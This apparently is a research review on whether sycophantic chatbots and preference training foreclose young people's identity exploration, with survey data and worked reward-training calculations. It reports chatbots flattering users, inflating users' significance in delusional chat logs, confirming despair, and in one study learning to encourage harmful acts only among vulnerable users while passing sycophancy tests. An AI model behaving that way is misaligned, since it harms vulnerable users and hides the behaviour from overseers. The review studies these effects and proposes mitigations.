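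But some friction discourages exploration. Hostility can stop people from talking about an identity at all, and in the family research by Allen and colleagues, fathers' challenges were associated with greater development only when the fathers were otherwise supportive.

A chatbot also removes friction only if it replaces conversations with people or makes their objections easier to dismiss. In the three-week experiment, people who used the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one. Three weeks may be too short to see withdrawal, and adults with jobs and families can't avoid other people as easily as a lonely teenager might.

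Making chatbots more argumentative wouldn't necessarily restore what Perry values. Meng warns in a letter that a less sycophantic chatbot might also seem less empathetic and less useful. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the challenging chatbot did no more for people's emotional well-being than the sycophantic one. Well-being is a poor measure of moral growth, so this doesn't refute Perry. But a chatbot's objection has little consequence for the user, who can close the window without having hurt anyone or having to face them the next day.

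## What surveys, interviews and chat logs show about young users

The chatbot experiments so far have involved adults. Evidence about teenagers comes mainly from surveys, interviews and online posts, which describe how people use chatbots in daily life but rarely show what effects the chatbots have.

### How many young people use chatbots for personal matters

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Black teenagers were more likely to have sought emotional support (21%) than Hispanic (13%) or white teenagers (8%). The researchers recruited teenagers through their parents. Only 18% of the parents were comfortable with teenagers using chatbots for emotional support, so some teenagers may not have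 reported it.

In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed US adolescents and young adults. Later articles usually put the share who used AI for such advice at about 13%, though some give a range of up to 20%. Using AI for emotional support is at least as common among slightly older users. In February 2026, one in five US adults under 30 reported it, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

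Broader questions often produce much higher figures. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* reports that 42% of US teenagers have used chatbots for friendship. But *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) explains that this figure includes teenagers who only knew someone with an AI companion.

*Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) cites a study in which 63% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. If a chatbot endorses an identity that a young person is still trying out, and nobody else knows about the conversation, friends and parents may not get the chance to offer another view.

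None of these figures measures how often young people discuss their identity with chatbots. A count of users seeking emotional support includes a teenager who wants comfort after an argument, but might miss one who asks a chatbot to call them by a new name they are trying out.

### Low self-esteem and friend-like use in Czech schools

A much larger survey bears more closely on who uses chatbots in this way. In *Multi-Domain Self-Esteem Profiles Associated with Adolescent Engagement with Conversational AI*, Vorac, Schmidtova and colleagues (2026) analysed online questionnaires that 42,772 Czech pupils aged 13 to 17 filled in at school. The researchers sorted the pupils into three groups by how they felt about themselves at home, at school and among peers.

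| Pupils who agreed or had done this | High self-esteem | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to AI as a friend | 25.1% | 29.7% | 42.8% |
| Think AI can replace friends | 10.7% | 13.9% | 22.6% |
| Told AI something they were ashamed to tell others | 8% | 11% | 20% |
| Find that AI helps when they feel lonely or sad | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| Talked to AI about relationships and feelings | 11% | 14% | 22% |
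| Talked to AI about sexuality | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| Like talking to AI because it responds the way they prefer | 10% | 10% | 15% |

When the groups are weighted by size, about 32% of all pupils had talked to AI as a friend, 15% had talked to it about relationships and feelings, and 8% about sexuality. The last two topics often relate to identity, but a pupil could also have asked for facts about contraception or advice on a friend's break-up.

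Pupils with low self-esteem were also more likely to feel that AI understood them better than people did. The paper gives two sets of figures for this, 21% against 8% in one place and 16% against 5% in another, but the gap is large in both.

The 30% of pupils in the "low self-esteem" group had low self-esteem relative to the other pupils. Their median scores were between 2.2 and 2.5 on scales from 1 to 4, at or just below the midpoint. Many of them probably had mixed feelings about themselves. The groups also overlapped considerably, so a pupil near a boundary could easily have ended up in a different one.

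### What might explain the link

Pupils who feel bad about themselves may seek out chatbots. Vorac and colleagues find this plausible because a chatbot replies at once and seems not to judge. They cite a Danish study of high-school students in which those who used chatbots for social support were lonelier than the others and tended to start these conversations when their mood was low.

Chatbots might also lower self-esteem. A pupil who confides in one every evening could see less of their friends and come to feel unpopular. In the three-week experiment, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, which tentatively supports this idea.

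Both could also have a common cause, such as the social anxiety or family stress that Vorac and colleagues mention. A pupil whose parents are always fighting may feel worthless at home and have nobody there to talk to. The published comparisons don't adjust for age or gender either, so differences between younger and older pupils, or between boys and girls, could explain part of the link.

All three explanations could be true at once. To separate them, researchers would need to measure self-esteem and chatbot use repeatedly and check which changed first. Vorac and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Huang and colleagues took this approach to adolescents' mental health and dependence on AI, and found that the adolescents' motives for using AI helped explain the link between the two.

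To find out whether chatbots affect how settled a young person's identity is, researchers would need to measure self-concept clarity, which is how consistent and confidently held a person's beliefs about themselves are. Even a long-term study of self-esteem wouldn't show this, because a pupil who is certain they are worthless could have low self-esteem and high clarity. If affirmation settles identities early, clarity should rise among pupils whose chatbots affirm them, and exploration should fall afterwards.

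### Why pupils with low self-esteem might like an affirming chatbot

The survey found that pupils with low self-esteem use chatbots more than others do. Self-verification theory might suggest the opposite if chatbots mostly praise their users, because it predicts that people with firmly negative self-views will come to distrust praise.

The contradiction may be only apparent, because Vorac and colleagues didn't ask whether the chatbots had praised pupils or agreed with their self-criticism. Many pupils in the low group also scored too close to the midpoint for the theory to make a clear prediction about them.

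The pupils may also have wanted a safe place to confide rather than feedback on themselves. Those with low self-esteem were about 2.5 times as likely as those with high self-esteem to have told AI something shameful, but only 1.5 times as likely to enjoy AI because it responded the way they preferred. This suggests that confiding mattered more to them than agreeable replies. The evidence is thin, because the second item combined liking AI with a reason for liking it, and pupils may have taken "the way I prefer" to mean tone, length or speed.

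### What young people say they want from chatbots

Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) provides some of the detail missing from the survey. It draws on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22, some of whom firmly opposed using AI for emotional support. The reasons given by those who did use it included not wanting to burden friends, fearing that people would use their secrets against them, and needing help at night. One young man turned to ChatGPT on a night when he felt empty and "without a purpose". This is close to the kind of conversation that could affect identity, but the account doesn't include ChatGPT's reply.

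The young people disagreed about the value of affirmation. One young man preferred ChatGPT to a therapist because it replied as if it had been through the same thing and "knows what you want to hear". A teenage girl thought the same quality was dangerous. Once something always agrees with you, she asked, "why would you go talk to somebody who might disagree with you?"

Another participant wanted an honest verdict on whether she was in the wrong in a conflict, and she asked ChatGPT because people close to her might take her side. But many of Cheng and colleagues' participants thought affirming chatbots were objective, so someone who wants the truth may accept flattery instead.

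The psychologist Thao Ha and her colleagues at Arizona State University wrote an article for *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* with two teenage advisers. According to ASU News, they worry that teenagers might replace difficult conversations with AI and might come to expect friends and partners to be as quick and approving as a chatbot. One Hopelab participant reported becoming irritated when friends didn't reply fast enough.

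Ha's team is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study that will collect data from their phones. The data could show whether chatbot use comes before or after changes in their relationships and mental health. To study identity foreclosure, the team would also have to measure identity exploration and commitment.

### Trying out identities with companion chatbots

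Companion chatbots play a character such as a friend, partner or parent. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about them that an AI model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Nobody verified the writers' ages. The researchers searched for words related to attachment, distress and overuse, so the posts can show what some users experience but not how common it is.

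Some writers used companion chatbots to try things out. One found it less awkward to try different pronouns with a chatbot than with a person, and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another practised romantic conversations and then felt confident enough to tell a crush about their feelings. It isn't clear from the posts whether the chatbots also told them what to conclude.

Other Reddit users felt role-play had changed them more than they wanted. One noticed that the characters they often played were affecting their behaviour and how they saw their personality. This resembles the shift in students who played extroverts online, though the Reddit users chose their characters and may have picked ones they already wanted to resemble.

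AI companions don't always affirm the identity a user presents. One writer specified a character's gender and pronouns, but the chatbot kept describing body parts that didn't match. Another wrote a female character who was interested only in women, and a male character still approached her romantically. A teenager testing an identity could find this as discouraging as a dismissive remark from a classmate.

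Some writers also described giving up sleep, schoolwork and time with other people. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real. Such attachment could limit exploration even if the chatbot endorses nothing the user says, because a teenager who avoids dating or new friends has fewer chances to learn what suits them.

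Adults describe some of the same benefits. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 adults who had used AI companions for four months to five years. One said putting feelings about identity and ethics into words sharpened their views and gave them a "greater sense of this is how I identify". They may have examined an identity more deeply, or they may have become more certain without considering alternatives. Another had become more confident and keener to meet people, but couldn't tell whether this came from the AI's "raw affirmation" or from working through personal problems.

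Eom and Renner recruited through Reddit forums for companion users, which people who dislike companions are less likely to visit. Their participants were also recalling changes that might have happened anyway. Still, the interviews show that affirmation can occur alongside greater interest in other people, which is some evidence that an affirming chatbot doesn't always lead to withdrawal.

### When a flattering story doesn't feel true

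Some AI tools rewrite people's accounts of themselves. In *Rewriting the Self*, 28 people aged 18 to 34, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a stressful experience. GPT-4o then wrote a more constructive first-person version, in which "I failed" might become "I am learning".

On five-point scales, the rewriting reduced participants' negative feelings by an average of 0.61 points. They rated the new version 0.61 points closer to the person they wanted to be, but 1.29 points further from the person they were. Their sense that the text was their own fell by 1.93 points.

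The same split between feelings and judgements appeared in research on self-verification in adults. The rewriting study isn't a good test of this split, because it had no comparison group and people would probably feel less ownership of any text someone else had rewritten.

Several participants resisted the more positive identity the AI gave them. One objected that a sentence committing them to embracing their "unique identity and values" sounded more certain than they felt. Another found the rewritten story so positive that it made their "dark side seem even darker". Young adults can therefore notice when an AI describes them too favourably or too confidently, at least when researchers ask them to examine the text line by line. A teenager skimming a quick reply may not notice.

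### Young people with few other places to turn

A chatbot may be more useful to someone who has little other support. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* cites a finding that four in ten US teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services. Ha and her colleagues suggest that chatbots could offer accessible information and guidance to teenagers who are disabled, LGBTQIA+ or living in rural areas, particularly those who can't get counselling.

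Some interviewees described this kind of help. A nonbinary young adult in the Hopelab study who was estranged from their family asked chatbots for the advice an older relative might have given. A young Black woman talked to ChatGPT about microaggressions because she felt her white best friend wouldn't understand them.

One of Eom and Renner's participants, who was autistic, felt safer talking to AI because people judged them for oversharing. They used a therapeutic chat every day for six months to analyse their social interactions, then deleted it after realising they could do this on their own. If that account is accurate, the chatbot taught them a skill. Another participant built a simulator for practising conversations with characters who approached relationships in different ways.

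Without an affirming chatbot, people in these situations may meet only silence or hostility, so affirmation might help them keep exploring. It could also lead them to use the chatbot in place of people who share their experience. The young woman who talked about microaggressions might have gained more from talking to someone who had also faced them, if she had known such a person.

Losing access can also harm users. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, some users supported limits on sexual content for minors but objected to age restrictions that also removed emotional and creative uses. One had relied on an app to manage their mental health and could no longer use it.

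These accounts of benefits deserve the same weight as the accounts of dependence, since both are self-reports. Neither shows how often chatbots help or harm isolated young people, or whether those who received affirmation later explored more or less.

### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Chat logs record what a chatbot wrote, which interviews and surveys can't reliably capture. Moore, Anthis and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who had experienced delusions and reported psychological harm. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human readers in 78% of the cases they checked.

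In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. One described a user's remark as the sort of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The researchers often saw a chatbot rephrase what someone had said, extend it, and tell them that they were unique and that their idea had great implications. This goes beyond agreement, because the chatbot adds claims the user hasn't made. Someone who is just curious about physics could start to see themselves as a great discoverer.

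Conversations also tended to go on longer after messages of this kind. The messages may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in an idea may also have prompted more of them.

The 37.5% figure comes from the chat logs of people who volunteered because they believed chatbots had harmed them. Many came from a support group for such people, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary chatbot use. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Only four participants gave their ages, all between 30 and 55, so the study can't show how chatbots talk to teenagers.

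There was also no comparison group of unharmed users. Chatbots may just as often ascribe grand significance to people who find it silly and ignore it. To find out what is typical for young users, researchers would need logs from teenagers chosen without regard to whether they had problems, and measures of how settled their identities were before the conversations began.

### Deaths and lawsuits involving teenagers

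Media reports have concentrated on the most severe cases. Two of the best known are those of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT. Both died by suicide, and their families sued the companies. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. Scientific American reports that several AI companies face legal action over teenagers' use of their chatbots.

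The claims in these lawsuits are allegations. Complaints usually quote the parts of a conversation that best support the family's case, and suicide rarely has a single cause. A court may also have to decide whether a company acted negligently, which is a different question from how chatbots affect the way young people see themselves.

Sycophantic agreement with negative thoughts, mentioned earlier, is still worth looking for because it appears in some of the reported transcripts. If those excerpts are representative, confirming a young person's despair was more dangerous than praising them.

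## Whether preference training turns users' wish for confirmation into a loop

Preference training could turn users' wish for confirmation into a loop with four links:

1. People who want confirmation rate affirming replies higher than other replies.
2. Their ratings reach training.
3. Training on those ratings makes the model more affirming.
4. Users who have received more affirmation then want more of it.

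The evidence is strongest for the third link. It is mixed for the first, incomplete for the second and very thin for the fourth.

### Whether people rate affirming replies higher

The claim that human ratings favour agreement comes largely from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which paid crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies.

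In another test, crowdworkers chose between a persuasive reply that agreed with a common misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. But they were judging a mistake that someone else had supposedly made. People who held the belief themselves might have chosen differently, especially if the belief was about themselves.

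A later audit by researchers at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker preference. It used an AI grader to score how far replies in three datasets validated the user's claims. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged replies as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted on replies to their own messages, and in Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compared four replies at a time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more validating reply than the less validating one.

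| What the user claimed | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported claims about themselves | Too few | Too few | −7.7 |

Much of the preference for validation came from cases where the user was right, so that preference isn't evidence that people like flattery. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users clearly favoured validation of mistaken claims about morals or relationships.

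The last row comes closest to a teenager describing what they are like. Annotators more often preferred the reply that did less to validate an unsupported self-description, which is the opposite of what the loop would require. However, the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, so chance could explain the gap if this one was near that minimum. The annotators may also have judged the replies as evaluators rather than as people hoping for confirmation.

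Experiments with live chatbots suggest that users penalize disagreement more than they reward extra agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful than the most sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47 out of 5) and less satisfying than any of the others. But neither sycophantic version scored reliably higher than the one with no special instructions.

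The ordinary version may already have been about as agreeable as users wanted. On test questions with two possible answers, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, whereas a neutral model would agree about half the time. If users' approval levels off at that point, training on their ratings would make a blunt model more agreeable but have little further effect on an agreeable one. That could also explain why 54.6% of people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the sycophantic chatbot to a neutral and a challenging one. However, Naveed and Fain's instructions changed warmth as well as agreement, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner.

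### Users who dislike flattery or doubt praise

Many users complain about flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied posts and comments from the second half of 2025 by 54,014 users of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some were irritated that replies opened by praising their question. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up tested it with deliberately bad business ideas, and it supported them all. Others who were dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation sought affirmation. The researchers searched for terms related to flattery, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common either attitude is.

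People who dislike flattery don't necessarily give it low ratings. *Alignment Without Understanding* cites studies in which people rated a computer more favourably after it flattered them, even when they knew the praise was insincere. A user may also give a useful answer a thumbs-up despite disliking the compliment at the start.

People with firmly negative self-views might rate praise lower once they have had time to compare it with what they believe about themselves. Their ratings wouldn't necessarily make chatbots less affirming, because a reward model scores each reply in the context of the conversation. It could learn to favour praise when users sound confident and agreement when they criticise themselves. If a user had just said that they push people away, the reply "You're right, you do push people away" could then score well.

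Users whose self-concept is still forming may be the least likely to drive the loop. In Markant's model, people who are unsure of a self-view put less trust in agreement with it, so they have less reason to rate agreement highly. No known study has measured how sure people are of their self-views and then had them rate chatbot replies.

### Whose ratings reach training

Paid raters are adults, so they can't directly pass on a teenager's wish for confirmation, but they may still prefer an affirming reply because it seems kind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) assumes that a reward model can learn such biases and that training can then amplify them.

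*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) conjectures that the bias is stronger when people rate replies to their own messages, because they may hold the mistaken belief their message expresses. The Meta audit partly supports this. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for validation was far stronger among Chatbot Arena's users than among the crowdworkers who imagined they had written the request. Across all claims, however, it was slightly stronger among the crowdworkers.

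The best-known example of user ratings being used in training comes from OpenAI. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the new version was excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The withdrawal does show that a developer can interrupt the process, at least when the change is obvious enough for people to complain.

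Meta has described two other projects in more detail. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the company's assistant would receive a heart emoji. Users gave one to only about 0.1% of messages, so a small group of enthusiastic users could strongly influence what the reward model learns.

In the other project, *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained AI characters for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They relied mainly on trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The researchers also used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. After each release, they used conversations with the new model to train the next one. This makes the training process a loop, but a loop involving users'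 wish for confirmation would also require that wish to change.

Neither project shows whether companies train on minors' feedback. Nie and colleagues list language, region and conversation length among their main criteria for selecting conversations, but not age. Instagram accepts users from the age of 13, so the data could include teenagers unless Meta removed them at another stage. Han and colleagues applied no major filter to the heart reactions used to train their reward model, but this doesn't show who gave them. Companies could answer the question by publishing how much of their training feedback comes from under-18s' accounts.

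### How a small preference becomes a large change

The third link depends on how training converts ratings into behaviour. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every reply a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

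If two replies have equal scores, people prefer each one half the time. More generally, reply A's score minus reply B's equals the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer A.

The developer then trains the main model to produce high-scoring replies, but subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the model might produce strange text that happens to score well. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares how likely the two versions of the model are to give each reply. If w is the weight of the penalty and there are only two possible replies, one affirming and one not, the best achievable result is:

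new odds of affirming = original odds × e^(score gap / w)

Dividing by w is what amplifies the raters' preference. With a weight of 0.1, training multiplies the score gap by ten.

Suppose that 30% of raters want confirmation and prefer the affirming reply 80% of the time, while the other 70% prefer it only 45% of the time. The pooled preference is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 55.5%, which gives odds of about 1.25 and a score gap of about 0.22. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply and the penalty weight is 0.1, the new odds are e^(0.22/0.1), or about 9 to 1, so the model affirms about 90% of the time. Without the minority, the preference would be 45%, the gap would be about −0.20, and the model would affirm only about 12% of the time.

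| Penalty weight | Affirming replies with all raters | Affirming replies without the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 2% |

The hypothetical minority has this much influence because the other raters are nearly indifferent. At a weight of 0.1, it would make the model favour affirmation if it made up more than about 14% of raters. The minority's preference also has to be strong. If people who want confirmation chose the affirming reply only 55% of the time, as they might if unsure of their self-views, the model would affirm 31% of the time instead of 90%.

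The calculation assumes that everyone rates equally often, that the reward model learns the pooled preference exactly, that training reaches the theoretical optimum, and that the model can't distinguish users in the minority from the rest. The result also depends on the model's original rate of affirmation. A model that originally affirmed 10% of the time would end up affirming about half the time.

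Developers also have practical reasons to stop training well before a model reaches the highest possible reward score. One version of Meta's social model got unusually high scores from the reward model trained on user conversations, but users engaged with it less deeply than with the previous version. Nie and colleagues then treated very high scores as a warning that the social model was exploiting errors in the reward model.

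### When training amplifies agreement

Real models can give many different replies, so Shapira and colleagues derived a more general condition. Training makes a model more sycophantic exactly when, among the replies the original model would give, e^(score / w) is higher on average for agreeing replies than for others. The change is also small if the original model almost always or almost never agrees, because its replies then vary little in whether they agree.

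A majority preference for agreement isn't always enough to meet this condition. For example, raters might prefer an agreeing reply to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth, excellent correction to the agreeing reply 99% of the time. The agreeing reply would win about 54% of all comparisons, yet the corrections would have a slightly higher average score. Strong training would favour the excellent correction even more. Whether a model escapes the effect may therefore depend on whether it can disagree very well or only produce clumsy corrections.

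Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They wrote prompts containing a user's mistake and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The prompts were factual questions, so the proportion may differ when users describe themselves.

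The earlier experiments by Sharma and colleagues had mixed results too. When they selected the replies that the reward model behind Claude 2 scored highest, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured declined. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's own preference training, but the model was already sycophantic before that training began, so preference training can't be the only cause.

These results suggest that even weak preferences like those in the Meta audit can lead to frequent affirmation. When one reply was more validating, people preferred it 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. In the invented example, a 55.5% preference rate was enough to produce affirmation 90% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the preferred replies may also have been better in other ways and many of the users' claims deserved agreement.

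### What changed in Meta's models

Han and colleagues show most directly what happens when a company rewards a model for pleasing its users. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions, then randomly assigned users to them. The version with a moderate weight received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with the highest weight received 28% more. In absolute terms, the 28% increase was small, from about 10 to about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

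The retrained models became more cheerful, which isn't the same as agreeing with users' self-views. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions, partly because people often react with a heart to a friendly goodbye. In one comparison, where a user said their day was going badly, the lower-scoring reply ended by asking what was on their mind, while the higher-scoring one offered reassurance and a list of resources. The drop in questions could matter more for identity exploration than the extra cheerfulness, because a question can prompt someone to consider an alternative. However, many of the missing questions were probably routine offers of further help.

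The social characters changed in a similar direction. Over 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Nie and colleagues changed the training data and methods along the way, so the figures don't isolate the effect of user ratings. A less preachy chatbot may also be better for teenagers who would otherwise stop listening.

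Models can become more affirming even without users' ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge score replies against written criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for supportiveness, which another AI model had written, rewarded replies that validated users' views. After 1,000 steps of training, models rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite values. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values produced changes in both directions. Still, the result means that an increase in affirmation doesn't prove that users' wishes caused it.

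### Models that learn who wants affirmation

In the worked example, every user received the same mixture of replies. If the model could recognise the minority who most wanted confirmation, it would affirm them more than 99.9% of the time and everyone else about 12% of the time. Across all users, the affirmation rate would be 38% instead of 90%. A developer who checked only the average would think the problem had shrunk, even though that minority would almost always be affirmed.

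Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of targeting in a simulation, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model on feedback from simulated users, some of whom described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only these vulnerable users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. The trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

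Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters would be less likely to cause this, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply. When users rate replies themselves, the conversation contains clues about the rater. A model might learn that someone who writes "I've finally worked out who I am" is likely to reward endorsement. But the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement far more consistently than real people probably would, and being gullible isn't the same as having an unsettled self-concept.

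Chatbots can also adapt to individual users without further training, and many do this by storing facts about a user and adding them to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models short profiles of invented users, each followed by a message containing a claim the model might wrongly accept. A profile that matched the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

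The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Newer models have since replaced most of the 14 models. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Even without a profile, earlier conversations with personal content increased agreement by about 2 points, while a long series of maths, science and coding questions slightly reduced it.

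Users who seemed closed to disagreement received much more inappropriate agreement than those who seemed open to it (34.2% against 14.0% without a profile). This could protect some teenagers who are still exploring, since someone who writes "I think I might be an introvert, but I'm not sure" seems open to another view. A teenager who writes "I'm an introvert and nobody gets it" seems less open, and may already have stopped looking for alternatives.

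A chatbot's memory could create a faster loop that doesn't involve ratings. If a teenager mentions not being a people person, the chatbot may store this as a fact and rely on it in later advice about clubs or jobs. The teenager may then treat the advice as new evidence and describe themselves more firmly, and the chatbot may store that description too. This is a particular concern for tentative identities because a stored note can easily outlast the doubt that went with it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested single replies to invented users, so they didn't observe this process.

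### Whether affirmed users want more

Researchers have found some signs that people return to chatbots they like. New users of Meta's assistant who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, with 8% higher odds for a ten-percentage-point increase in that share. But people who start out enthusiastic may give more hearts and return more often regardless of the replies. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were also more willing to return to an affirming chatbot, but they reported only what they expected to do.

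Nie and colleagues have stronger evidence about what people do, because they randomly assigned users to old and new versions of the social model for a week. Seven of the eight new versions increased engagement. One version produced the largest rise in how many people used the characters and how often, at 8.8%, and another produced the largest rise in how much active users engaged, at 19.4%. The new versions also refused fewer harmless requests, stayed in character better and could send pictures, so the increases can't be attributed to affirmation.

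People can use a chatbot more without wanting more affirmation from it. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people exchanged about as many messages with the most sycophantic version as with the accuracy-first one (3.28 against 3.57 per topic). The tasks were short and assigned, so they left little room for a desire for affirmation to grow. A better test would give people an affirming or a neutral chatbot for several weeks, then offer both groups the same choice between affirming and non-affirming replies. If the group with the affirming chatbot chose affirmation more often, that would directly support the fourth link.

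Children with low self-esteem read more praise after winning a popularity contest than after losing one, but that doesn't show that people want stronger affirmation as they receive more. The complaints on Reddit suggest that repeated praise can become tiresome.

The demand for affirmation could also rise without any individual wanting more of it. Some Reddit users who disliked ChatGPT's flattery wrote instructions to suppress it or compared its replies with those of Claude and Gemini. If people like them switch to another product, a growing share of the remaining ratings will come from users who enjoy affirmation, and the next round of training would favour affirmation more strongly. Developers could check for this by following users over time and comparing the ratings of those who leave with the ratings of those who stay.

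## Changes to training and oversight that might protect exploration

Developers can change which user ratings count in training, how much the chatbot is rewarded for agreeing, or what it assumes about the person it is talking to. Researchers have tried most of these changes on factual questions or shopping advice, but no known study has tested whether any of them helps a teenager keep exploring.

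### Instant ratings and later judgements

The simplest change is to stop rewarding models for thumbs-up and heart reactions, which people often give before comparing a reply with what they believe about themselves. This might help, since in Meta's experiments, models trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Giving the ratings less weight helps less than it might seem to, because training magnifies whatever preference remains. Suppose 55.5% of raters preferred the affirming reply and training produced a model that affirmed 90% of the time. If nothing else in training favored either reply, halving the weight of those ratings would still leave the model affirming 75% of the time.

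Dropping user ratings altogether also has a drawback, because users have a stake in the conversation and notice when a chatbot is preachy or has missed the point. Without their ratings, a developer depends more on paid raters, who also tend to favour validating responses.

Another option is to ask people for their judgement later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings from simulated customers who already knew how their purchases had turned out. Human participants did better and were more satisfied with this assistant than with one trained on immediate ratings. The result fits Swann's finding that people with negative self-views move away from praise once they have had time to think.

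An identity may take years to turn out well or badly, though, while a purchase takes days. The reply may also have changed the person who later judges it. A teenager who has come to see themselves as a loner could be grateful a month later to the chatbot that agreed with them, so delayed ratings would detect regret but miss cases where the user had adapted to the reply. A developer could reward exploration itself, perhaps by checking whether users went on to consider other options, but that might teach a chatbot to keep people ruminating. It would also mean tracking minors for months.

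### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreeing replies by just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. The table shows this reduction and the changes to ratings applied to the invented case, in which the model started out affirming half the time.

| Change | Replies that affirm after training |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Halve the weight of the ratings | 75% |
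| Use later ratings, in which only 48% prefer the affirming reply | 31% |
| Subtract 0.15 from the affirming reply's score | 67% |
| Subtract 0.22 | 50% |
| Subtract 0.30 | 31% |

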